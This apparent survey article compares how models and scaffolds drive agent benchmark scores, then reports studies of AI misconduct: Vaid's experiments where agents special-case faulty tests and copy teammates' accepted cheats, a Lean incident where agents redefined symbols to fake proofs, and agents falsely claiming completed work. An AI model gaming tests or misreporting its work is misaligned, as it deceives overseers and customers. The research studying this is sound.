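The pair effect is the part of a score that the model and scaffold effects don't explain, such as the advantage of a scaffold tuned for one model. If each model ran in only one scaffold, nobody could tell whether a high score came from the model or the scaffold. The public results for SWE-bench Verified are close to this, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. Bulut therefore kept removing entries whose model had only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model until none were left. The remaining 35 entries cover ten models and ten scaffolds.

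The study's second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Its models and scaffolds overlap much more than the first benchmark's, because many models ran in the same reference scaffold as well as in others. The table breaks down the variance in ability, with 95% intervals where Bulut reports them.

| Entries | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
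| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 that overlap | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 98 that overlap | 91% | 5% | 4% |

In a further check on Terminal-Bench, Bulut estimated each model's effect using only the other scaffolds, then compared it with the model's ability in the reference scaffold. The correlation was 0.95 across the 25 models with both measures. This is the clearest evidence that a model's ability carries over from one scaffold to another, at least when the models range from weak to strong.

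Scaffolds can make a large practical difference even when they account for a small share of the variance. In the 35 overlapping entries, the scaffold variance is 0.85, so the standard deviation is about 0.92 on the log-odds scale. Moving from an average scaffold to one that is a standard deviation better would raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to about 72%. On Terminal-Bench, an improvement of one standard deviation would raise it from 50% to about 62%.

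The pair effects are smaller, but both benchmarks show clear statistical evidence of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in the software company EPAM's agent, where GPT-4o got one of its worst, 26%. GPT-4o reached 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took pairs of models that had run in the same two scaffolds and tested whether the gap between the scaffolds was the same for both models. The gap differed in six of nine cases, and in some the better scaffold for one model was the worse one for the other. This is compatible with Bulut's results, because a difference can be real and still be small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

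### Three scaffolds with almost the same score

The smallest scaffold effect comes from SWE-Bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues ran three open models on all 642 tasks in three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and cuts off any command that takes longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
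|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold accounted for 0.29% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. The model accounted for 2.65%, the interaction between the two for 0.36%, and the task for 31.7%. None of these explained the remaining 65%.

Scores this close to 100% might leave too little room for scaffolds to make a difference, but the two stronger models also varied little on the 51 hardest tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold, and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45. Inkling, the weakest of the three, solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. Comparing scaffolds may therefore matter more for buyers of weaker or cheaper models, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

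Token use differed more than scores. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, where its score was only 1.5 points higher. A company that compared only success rates would miss this saving. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds, so choosing Pi would save few tokens, if any, with that model.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree partly because they divide by different totals. Dan and colleagues count all the variation in individual attempts, most of which comes from the tasks and from chance, while Bulut counts only the variation in ability. When the task and the unexplained remainder are left out for SWE-Bench Pro V2, the model accounts for 80% of the remaining variation, the scaffold for 9% and the combination of the two for 11%. The share that was 0.3% of the full total is then close to what Bulut found,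 although one study measures raw successes and the other log-odds.

The choice of models affects the split even more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three similar models and tested them in scaffolds that ranged from deliberately poor to elaborate. The same calculation for their results attributes about 88% to the scaffold and 3% to the model, almost the reverse of Bulut's result for Terminal-Bench. Bulut's SWE-bench entries span three years and range from less than 1% to 79% of tasks solved. If the ten models in the overlapping part had been more alike, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 5.11, the scaffold's share would have risen from 14% to 60% with the same scaffolds. Such a percentage therefore applies to the particular group of models and scaffolds tested, and it may be quite wrong for the two or three models on a buyer's shortlist.

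A model's benchmark score also depends on how much of the task the scaffold does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, ComtradeBench, in which an agent must collect trade records page by page, remove duplicates and handle failed requests. The benchmark's usual scaffold did all this in ordinary code. On the task with duplicate records, seven models ranging from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Fable 5 submitted exactly the same data. When the models had to do the work themselves, four still submitted perfect records, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other two scored zero.

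The shop could have ordinary code look up the price of a kettle and set the refund, so that the model can't enter $80 instead of $40. A weaker and cheaper model might then do the job as well as the top model on a benchmark that requires models to work out such amounts themselves.

These differences in method do not fully explain the gap between the two studies' results. Putting Bulut's variances for the overlapping SWE-bench entries into Hardy and colleagues' formula, with two scaffolds and unlimited tasks, gives a reliability of 0.97, while Hardy and colleagues report 0.55 for SWE-bench Verified Mini. The two studies used different entries, and the Mini benchmark compares a specialist scaffold with a general-purpose one that did very badly with some models. The lower figure is also based on little data. The benchmark has 24 models but only 26 combinations of model and scaffold, so nearly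 every model ran in just one of the two scaffolds.

A lack of data cannot explain all the low values, however. The customer-service benchmark has 23 models in 42 combinations, but its ceiling is only 0.67. Bulut's higher figures come from two coding benchmarks, neither of which tests how an agent talks to customers.

Terminal-Bench has the most overlap between models and scaffolds, and the narrowest intervals. Its results are good reason to believe that a much stronger model will stay ahead in most reasonable scaffolds. When models are similar in strength, the choice of scaffold can easily matter more than the choice of model.

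### Differences that may be chance

A comparison of scaffolds needs enough runs to separate the scaffolds' effect from the variation between attempts. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues show how hard this is on τ-bench, the customer-service test. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the four scaffolds that come with it. Switching scaffolds changed one model's success rate by as much as 26.7 points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another.

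Each of these success rates comes from 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so 26.7 points is a difference of four tasks. If a model had an even chance on every task, two sets of 15 attempts in the same scaffold would differ by at least four successes about one time in five. The researchers also had many pairs of results to compare, so finding a gap this large somewhere is even less surprising. They acknowledge that the variation between single attempts is about as large as the differences they found. In their data, the scaffold accounts for 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%, but from so few attempts it is uncertain even which of the two accounts for more.

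Liu and colleagues found five combinations of model and scaffold that teams had submitted to SWE-bench Verified more than once. The median gap between a combination's best and worst entries was 5.4 points. One team's three entries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 39.6% to 62.8%, probably because the team kept improving its scaffold. For models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Chance and new versions of the same scaffold can therefore explain some of the typical gap between scaffolds, but probably not most of it.

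Errors in the records can also look like scaffold effects. Bulut found faulty result files for two SWE-bench entries. One file marked every task as a failure, although the team had reported a score of 69.6%. Keeping the two entries in the analysis would have made the estimated variance of the pair effects more than five times as large.

### Medical tasks

Most of this evidence comes from software engineering, where agents have good tools and programs can check their work. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) made a similar comparison in medicine, running five open models in five scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, on 107 tasks. It ran every model in every scaffold three times, so it has none of the gaps that complicate the leaderboard data.

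The tasks are of four kinds: making a clinical calculation from a patient's record, finding a fact in a long medical history, processing clinical data (for instance, to find matching patients or trials), and navigating websites to resolve a refused insurance claim.

The scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores, and the model and variation between repeated runs accounted for the rest. In Bulut's data, the scaffold and pair effects together account for 19% for the overlapping SWE-bench entries and 12% for Terminal-Bench, so the medical result is somewhat higher but of the same order. No scaffold was best for every model and task.

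Wang and colleagues also examined why the scaffolds' scores differed. In most cases, the scaffolds differed more in how often the agent answered at all than in how good its answers were on questions it answered under both scaffolds. A missing answer, like a malformed reply, is easy for a program to detect.

For Google's Gemma 4, the effect of the scaffold depended on the task. When finding facts in long medical histories, it was right 49% of the time in a scaffold called ZeroClaw and 77% in Codex. On the clinical data tasks, it solved almost nothing in either. A better scaffold can help a model use an ability it has, but none of the ready-made scaffolds made up for the ability Gemma 4 seemed to lack. The models in the study are fairly small, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, and stronger ones might depend less on the scaffold.

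### A model in an untried scaffold

A buyer often knows how a model did in other people's scaffolds and wants to predict how it will do in a new one. Bulut tested such predictions by hiding some leaderboard entries, estimating the model and scaffold effects from the rest, and predicting the hidden scores. The table shows the average prediction error in percentage points.

| What the other entries included | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
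|---|---|---|
| Both the model and the scaffold | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Only one of the two | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| Neither | 11.7 | 19.6 |

The SWE-bench figure in the first row covers pairs of models and scaffolds that had never been run together. A much simpler method, averaging the model's scores in other scaffolds, did about as well on those pairs, with an error of 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the simpler method's error was 4.9 points. Once Bulut knew the model, information about the scaffold improved the predictions little.

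The second row is closer to the shop's situation, because the shop has written its own scaffold and can't look up how other models did in it. The row combines new scaffolds with new models, so it is only a rough guide, but an average error of 11 points is large. If a model's record suggested a success rate of 80%, a result of 69% would not be unusual. This estimate also assumes that the shop's tasks resemble the benchmark's.

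Choosing between two models is easier than predicting either one's score, because a poor scaffold may hold both of them back. What can reverse their order is the pair effect. Suppose one model is ahead by d on the log-odds scale, and the pair effects are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In a new scaffold, the chance that the order reverses is

Φ(−d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Bulut's estimates of σ are 0.31 for Terminal-Bench and 0.56 for the overlapping SWE-bench entries. If one model has a 73% chance on a task where the other has 50%, then d is 1, and the chance of a reversal is between 1% and 10%. If the first model has only a 55% chance on that task, d is 0.2, and the chance of a reversal is between 32% and 40%. The record fits this pattern. Among pairs of models that had run in the same two scaffolds on SWE-bench, the order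 reversed in two of 15 comparisons, both times between models with similar scores.

A buyer can therefore use a leaderboard to rule out models that are far behind, but should not pay much more for one that leads by two or three points without trying it first. The trial can be short. In Bulut's data, the success rate on 25 randomly chosen tasks differed from the full SWE-bench score by 7.0 points on average, compared with 11 points for predictions made without a trial. Choosing the 25 tasks to match the agent's level and allowing for their difficulty reduced the error to 3.2 points. The shop doesn't know how difficult its own tasks are, so it would have to start with a random selection of real refund requests, run in its own scaffold.

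## Agents that rarely cheat alone and cheat in a team

A trial of 25 refund requests tests one agent at a time, but some applications use many agents that read and build on each other's work, so one agent's misconduct can influence the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this risk, with the design, sample size and predictions for each fixed in advance. The misconduct was reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to pass without doing the task properly.

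### A test that correct code cannot pass

The agents worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which each problem has one visible test that expects a wrong answer. The task might be to write a program that adds two numbers, while one test expects 2 and 3 to make 6. The instructions told agents not to change or bypass the tests and not to write special cases for the tests' inputs. An agent that could not complete the task had to write "ABORT" and explain why.

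An honest agent could therefore report the fault or submit correct code that failed the tests, while a cheating agent could add a line that returned 6 whenever the inputs were 2 and 3. A program flagged suspicious submissions. Language models that did not know the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a tenth of the rest. The models classified code as honest if it used a general formula that happened to fit the tests.

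In the team experiments, each agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Most entries carried a label, "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Correct code always failed the faulty test, so these labels marked honest work as rejected and successful cheating as accepted.

Vaid counts 20,111 agents, including each agent once for every round it took part in. They came from six commercial models, but 16,129 of them (80%) came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the results are about that one model.

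### From 7% to 94%

Of 60 agents working alone, 4 cheated (7%). In teams of 4 and 16, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

The contrast between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of the teammate's cheat, because the team instructions also contained an extra sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With this sentence, 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Lone agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. Rewording had only modest effects in most alignment tests, but this sentence added new information about how to succeed.

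The contrast between 94% and 4% could also partly reflect differences between the problems. Agents saw an accepted cheat only if a teammate had already cheated, which may have happened more often on problems where cheating was easy. Other experiments avoided this by planting real cheats from earlier runs in the file. The table shows how often agents cheated with different numbers of accepted cheats in the file, based on 78 agents per figure.

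| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These are the fairest figures for the effect of a teammate's cheat, and the effect is still very large. They also show that a test without teammates can give the wrong idea of which model is safer. GPT-4.1 cheated slightly less than GPT-5.6 Terra when there was no cheat to see, although chance could explain that gap. It cheated far more than Terra when the file contained one cheat.

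Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so it had evidently understood the problem. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A good result may therefore not hold for another version of the model or another kind of team.

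### Rejected cheats still spread

Labelling a cheat as rejected made agents less likely to copy it, but most still did. Telling agents in one line that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with verdicts from an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) also cheated. Vaid describes no comparison group that saw an empty file in this experiment, so some of those agents might have cheated anyway.

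Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came early. When the cheat had no label, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was marked as accepted. With one unlabelled cheat among the work of six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. But an honest agent's explanation for giving up made almost no difference when it appeared in the file of submissions instead of the chat.

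Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, because agents cannot write special cases for tests they cannot see. A system could also delete rejected cheats from the shared file so that other agents never read them. Vaid did not test this.

### How one agent's cheat affects another

When an agent opened the shared file, its teammate's code became part of its prompt. The cheat could then affect the agent's output, just as a retrieved document or a planted instruction could, without any change to the model's weights.

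The same thing could happen to the shop if it runs several refund agents that share a log of past cases. Suppose one agent splits a $160 refund into two $80 payments to avoid the $100 approval rule, and the payment system accepts both. Any agent that later consults the log will find this workaround marked as successful.

Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. Vaid compares the acceptance label to a social norm, since people also break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating even when agents had no cheat to copy. Changing only the label on a cheat changed how many agents copied it. Some agents cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, though such reasoning can leave out the real cause.

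Vaid looked for signs of permission inside an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe, which is a simple measure computed from the model's internal activity. On the probe's scale, 0 corresponds to working alone and 1 to being told that cheating is allowed. The model averaged 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The 95% intervals overlap, so this is weak support.

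The cheat may also show agents how to pass a test they could not pass honestly, which would explain why most of them copied cheats marked as rejected. The form of the code mattered too, since 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Most of the effect occurred even without a teammate. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

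Both explanations probably play a part. The experiments show that the text in the file causes cheating, but not that agents respond to group approval the way people do. For an application, the remedy to try depends on which explanation matters more. Correcting the labels should help a lot if agents cheat mainly because the file seems to permit it, but the code itself must be removed if they cheat mainly because it shows them how.

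### New problems and large networks

In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file but their earlier work still in the prompt. Of these agents, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that chance could explain. The tendency to cheat lasted mainly as long as the conversation did. An application that starts a new conversation for each customer therefore has some protection, unless it gives its agents a shared memory.

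Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours over five rounds. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted correct code, and none of the entries carried an "accepted" label. Cheating occurred in 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the overall share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%.

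These figures come from a single programming problem. All 3,055 agents that worked on a different problem followed the rule, although their networks also contained a planted cheater. Vaid does not explain the difference. The experiment shows that one cheat can spread a long way without approval, but two problems are too few to show how often this happens.

Agents can also start cheating when no teammate has cheated. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated, compared with 0% of those that saw an empty file. Being in a large team did not have this effect on its own. Only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the file was empty.

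### Deployed teams

Vaid's tasks differ from most real work in ways that encourage cheating. Every problem had a test that correct code could not pass, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. In a company's software, most tests are correct, so honest work usually passes. The 94% is therefore closer to an estimate of what can happen once a faulty check has accepted a cheat and other agents can read it. It does not estimate how often deployed agents cheat.

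That situation can arise without anyone planting a cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes research agents that had to write proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. One agent found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques and found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The 14% of agents that cheated is far below Vaid's 94%, but Vaid's figure covers only agents that had seen an accepted cheat.

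The spread of cheating is harder to measure in such incidents than in an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have influenced them less than it seems. Vaid's planted cheats avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents saw them.

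### What a low solo rate implies for a team

A safety test on a single agent estimates how often it misbehaves when there is no misconduct to copy. Call this rate q, and let r be the rate when the agent can see at least one accepted cheat. If an agent has n teammates who each cheat independently with probability q in the first round, and the system accepts every cheat, its chance of cheating in the second round is

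q(1 − q)ⁿ + r(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

For GPT-4.1, the table above gives q = 0.09 and r = 0.86. With three teammates, the chance that at least one cheats is about 25%, and the agent's own chance of cheating rises from 9% to 28%. With 15 teammates, these figures are 76% and 67%. Real cheating would probably cluster on certain problems, so fewer teams would include a cheater and the increase would be smaller. But a rate that looks tolerable for one agent can become high in a team, and a solo test does not measure r.

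Some developers have begun to test contact between agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between agents, including how the model responds to messages from outside agents. A team that has a safety test for a single agent could extend it by describing in the prompt a colleague whose misconduct was accepted, as Vaid did.

### Instructions that improved a model's reports

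The surrounding product can also make a model behave better than it does in a test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, according to the system card's summary, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and reports that they substantially reduce the omissions.

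This is a company's account of its own product, and it concerns honest reporting by one agent, not cheating in a team. It still shows that a model may do better in Codex than a poor result for the model alone suggests.

Instructions do not always work so well. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had a clear rule against cheating. Telling GPT-4.1 that the shared file was for information only reduced copying only slightly, from 86% to 80%, while a note that the test was faulty reduced it to 44%. The same note reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's rate only from 95% to 81%.

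If the shop built its refund assistant on GPT-6.2 Sol, the assistant would not automatically get the instructions that OpenAI wrote for Codex. When an order lookup failed, it might tell the customer that the request was being handled without mentioning the failure. The shop could write its own instruction to report such problems, then make some lookups fail on purpose and check whether the replies mention the failures.

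## Three business applications measured from end to end

A team can check whether an application's reports are true only by comparing them with what the application did. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (October 2026), Grynets and colleagues made this comparison for three working prototypes. They work for EPAM, a consultancy that builds such systems for other companies.

The migration agent translates programs written for Oracle, a commercial database, so that they run on PostgreSQL, a free one. The chatbot answers developers' questions from a collection of documents. The support agent responds to events in Jira, Confluence and Outlook, where it can create tickets, edit pages and send emails. One of its components sorts incoming messages by what the sender wants.

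| Test | Held fixed | Varied | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | 216 program units, the models | Prompt version, repairs to the test system | One per version |
| Chatbot | Document search, scenarios | Nine models, then three finalists | 15 per finalist |
| Support agent, frameworks | GPT-4o, 49 tasks | Four frameworks | One per task |
| Support agent, models | One framework, 49 tasks | Six models | One per task |
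| Message sorting | 40 messages | Three models, two sets of descriptions | Five per combination |

EPAM benefits commercially from the idea that public scores are not enough, and it has not published its raw data. But many of the findings reflect badly on its own systems, which makes them easier to believe.

### Translations that install and still fail

The migration agent splits Oracle files into units, such as a table or a function, and translates each unit after the ones it depends on. It uses fixed rules for the simplest units, a cheap model for harder ones and a stronger model for the hardest. The agent then tries to install and run each translation in PostgreSQL, and repairs it if something fails. It marks a unit as accepted if the translation passes every check available for that unit.

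In a broad test on 1,448 code fragments, the agent accepted 91.9%, but only 284 fragments, about a fifth, had been installed or run. Most of the others referred to tables that were not in the test set, so the agent could only inspect their code.

PostgreSQL installs a function without checking that the tables and procedures mentioned in its body exist, so a function that reads from a missing table installs without an error and fails when someone calls it. For this reason, about 78% of PostgreSQL's "ok" results were no evidence that the code would run. If a team rewarded an automatic prompt optimiser whenever PostgreSQL accepted the code, the optimiser could learn to put every statement inside a function to avoid the check.

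For a stricter test, the researchers took 216 units from 34 public example files, ran the originals on a real Oracle database, and compared the results. They called a unit demonstrably correct if the agent accepted it and Oracle's behaviour did not contradict it, or if the translation failed with exactly the error that Oracle raises. By this standard, 108 units were correct.

The agent accepted 114 units and 108 units were correct, but only 89 were in both groups. The other 25 accepted units were wrong or impossible to verify. The agent did not accept the other 19 correct units because they raised an error, though Oracle raises the same error. One of the wrong translations it accepted updated a row that Oracle leaves unchanged, and another called the wrong procedure and finished without an error where Oracle reports one.

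Only 56 of the remaining 108 units had real defects. The test system could not check another 23, and 9 never ran because a unit they depended on had failed. The last 20 fell into other categories. The 50% figure therefore underestimates accuracy if many untested units were right, and overestimates it if the tests missed faults.

The researchers also checked all 61 failures from one run by hand and found only 27 faulty translations. In 14 cases the translation correctly raised the same error as Oracle, and in eight others Oracle also rejects the test input. Most of the rest came from limits of the test system, which had once recorded a network outage as 109 failed translations.

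An earlier run with an older prompt had produced 98 correct units. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that two runs of the same configuration differ by about ten units, so the increase to 108 may be chance. By November the count had reached 167 of 224. Much of that rise came from repairs to the test system, where a single fault had blocked 21 groups of units.

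### A chatbot that passed half its scenarios

After choosing the chatbot's search settings, the researchers compared nine models to decide which one it would use. They ran the three finalists three times on each of five scenarios, and each passed all 15 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest average correctness, 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 0.989 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.977.

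Chance could explain these gaps. The judge was also a GPT-5.6 model, and LLM judges tend to favour answers from their own family. Choosing Terra was reasonable, but the results do not show that it is the best of the three.

The chosen configuration passed only five of the researchers' ten scenarios. In four of the failures, the chatbot did not run the document search that the question required. In the fifth, it cited only one of the two necessary groups of sources. A separate model, the router, decides which tools the chatbot uses. Changing only the router improved tool use in all four search failures and turned two of them into passes. The model that the team had carefully compared was therefore not the main cause of the failures.

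### Work reported and work done

The support agent's 49 tasks use invented tickets, pages and emails, which start in the same state in every run. An effect is a change to that state, such as a new ticket or a sent email. The average number of effects per run ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across four frameworks using GPT-4o, and from 0.5 to 1.8 across six models in one framework, LlamaIndex.

| Model in LlamaIndex | Effects per run | Runs with no effect | Of those, claimed success |
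|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 28 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5 | 27 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5 | 24 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 27 | 14 |

The choice of model made more difference than the choice of framework. However, like the variance shares on public leaderboards, this result depends on which models and frameworks are compared. The frameworks might have differed more with a more active model than GPT-4o.

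More effects do not always mean better work, and the researchers have not yet checked whether the effects were the right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 created 13 Confluence pages that nobody had asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent no emails in the tasks that involved writing one. Fifteen tasks needed a contact address that no tool could supply, so an agent that sent nothing on those tasks may have had no better option.

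The false claims of success are more worrying. GPT-4o changed nothing in 27 of its 49 LlamaIndex runs, yet in 14 of those it reported that the work was done. The detection method may have miscounted a few answers that only quoted past events. A dashboard that counted completed runs would have shown 100%, because every run in the framework comparison ended with a final answer and no tool call failed. In CrewAI, another framework, GPT-4o made only five false claims in 21 runs that changed nothing, but it used about four times as many tokens.

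GPT-5.5 completed as little of the work as GPT-4o, but its replies usually made this clear. Customers can ask a person for help if they learn that a refund did not go through, but may wait for days if they get a false confirmation.

### How far to trust a report of success

Researchers have found the same problem in other kinds of tests, at widely different rates. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that signalled completion did so falsely in 75.8% of their failures, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). The rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports on agents that had to carry out a complete review. In 52.8% of the runs that left part of the review undone, the agent claimed to have completed it, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

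These figures describe failed or incomplete runs, but a company sees a report of success and wants to know how likely it is to be false. Let f be the share of tasks that an agent fails and c the share of failures in which it claims success. If it also claims success whenever it succeeds, the share of its success reports that are false is

fc / (1 − f + fc)

If an agent claims success on every task it completes and on 75.8% of the tasks it fails, 7.8% of its claims are false when it fails one task in ten. When it fails half its tasks, 43% are false. Its claims of success therefore become less reliable on harder work, even if it is no more likely to misreport a failure.

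Differences in how well agents can check their results may explain some of the variation between studies in how often their claims of success are correct. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in 99% to 100% of the altered tasks, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), three configurations of robot-control agents could check the result with camera images and contact sensors, and 88% to 98% of their claims of success were correct.

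One of the altered web tasks closely resembles a refund. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and stopped without checking the order. The shop's program could reread the payment record before letting the assistant confirm a refund. In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026), Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues similarly recommend that the model in all three EPAM applications propose an action, and that ordinary code authorise it and record the outcome.

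### A prompt that helped one model

The rewritten prompt that raised accuracy on one deployment and lowered it on another was for the support system's message sorter. It briefly described each intent, meaning something a sender might want. The researchers tested the old and new descriptions on the same 40 messages, five times with each model.

| Model | Accuracy with old descriptions | Change with new descriptions |
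|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 89.7% | +4.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.3% | −3.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.1% | 0.0 points |

Each change amounts to between one and two messages per run. To decide whether such a change is real, Grynets and colleagues use a noise rule. If Δ is the difference between the average scores of two configurations, they report an effect only if

|Δ| > (highest₁ − lowest₁) + (highest₂ − lowest₂)

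where the terms on the right are the highest and lowest scores in repeated runs of each configuration. The gain on GPT-4.1 nano passes this test and the loss on DeepSeek-V4-Flash does not. The evidence therefore shows that the rewrite helped one model, and it gives no good reason to expect the same benefit with the others. It does not establish that the rewrite did any harm.

GPT-4.1 nano kept confusing two of the intents, and the team wrote new descriptions to separate them. The other two models did not confuse these intents, which is probably why the new descriptions did not help them. Because the benefit depends on which intents a model confuses, a team that replaces the model has to measure the effect of the descriptions again.

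Prompts tuned for one model sometimes improve another's results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried prompts tuned for one model on others, and accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), advice drawn from a model's own reasoning raised its score by an average of 3.5 points, and advice drawn from another model's reasoning raised it by 1.3. But in a language-reasoning test in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts borrowed from other models lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. An old prompt is a sensible starting point for a new model, but the gain measured on the old model does not reliably predict the gain on the new one.

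The noise rule is strict. Suppose an old prompt scores 80, 82 and 84 in three runs and a new one scores 86, 87 and 88. The averages differ by 5 points, but the two ranges add up to 6, so under the rule this doesn't count as an effect, even though every new run scored higher than every old one. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level in a Welch t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages. Grynets and colleagues label such results "suggestive".

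The simulations also show that the rule becomes less sensitive as runs are added, because the range of a set of scores tends to widen. To detect a difference 80% of the time, the rule needs a gap of 4.65 standard deviations with three runs per configuration and 7.17 with ten. The gap the t-test needs shrinks from 3.51 to 1.32, so the t-test is the better choice for a team with ten runs.

### Scoring an agent that does nothing

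The most useful check in the study takes almost no effort. Before trusting a metric, the researchers use it to score a null agent, which takes no action and returns nothing. If the null agent scores as well as the real one, the metric is unfit to be a headline result.

EPAM's migration agent failed this check. One metric compared the errors raised by Oracle with those raised by the translation, and gave full marks if neither raised any. Oracle raised no error on 11 of the first 20 units. An empty script therefore matched Oracle exactly on 11 units, while the agent matched it on only one, according to the November follow-up by Grynets and colleagues.

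Public benchmarks can have the same fault. A null agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because the right response to some requests is to refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a customer who wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state, so it passes. On the retail tasks, where refusals are rarer, a null agent scored 6%. A benchmark can avoid this problem. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a null agent passed none of the 397 validation tasks.

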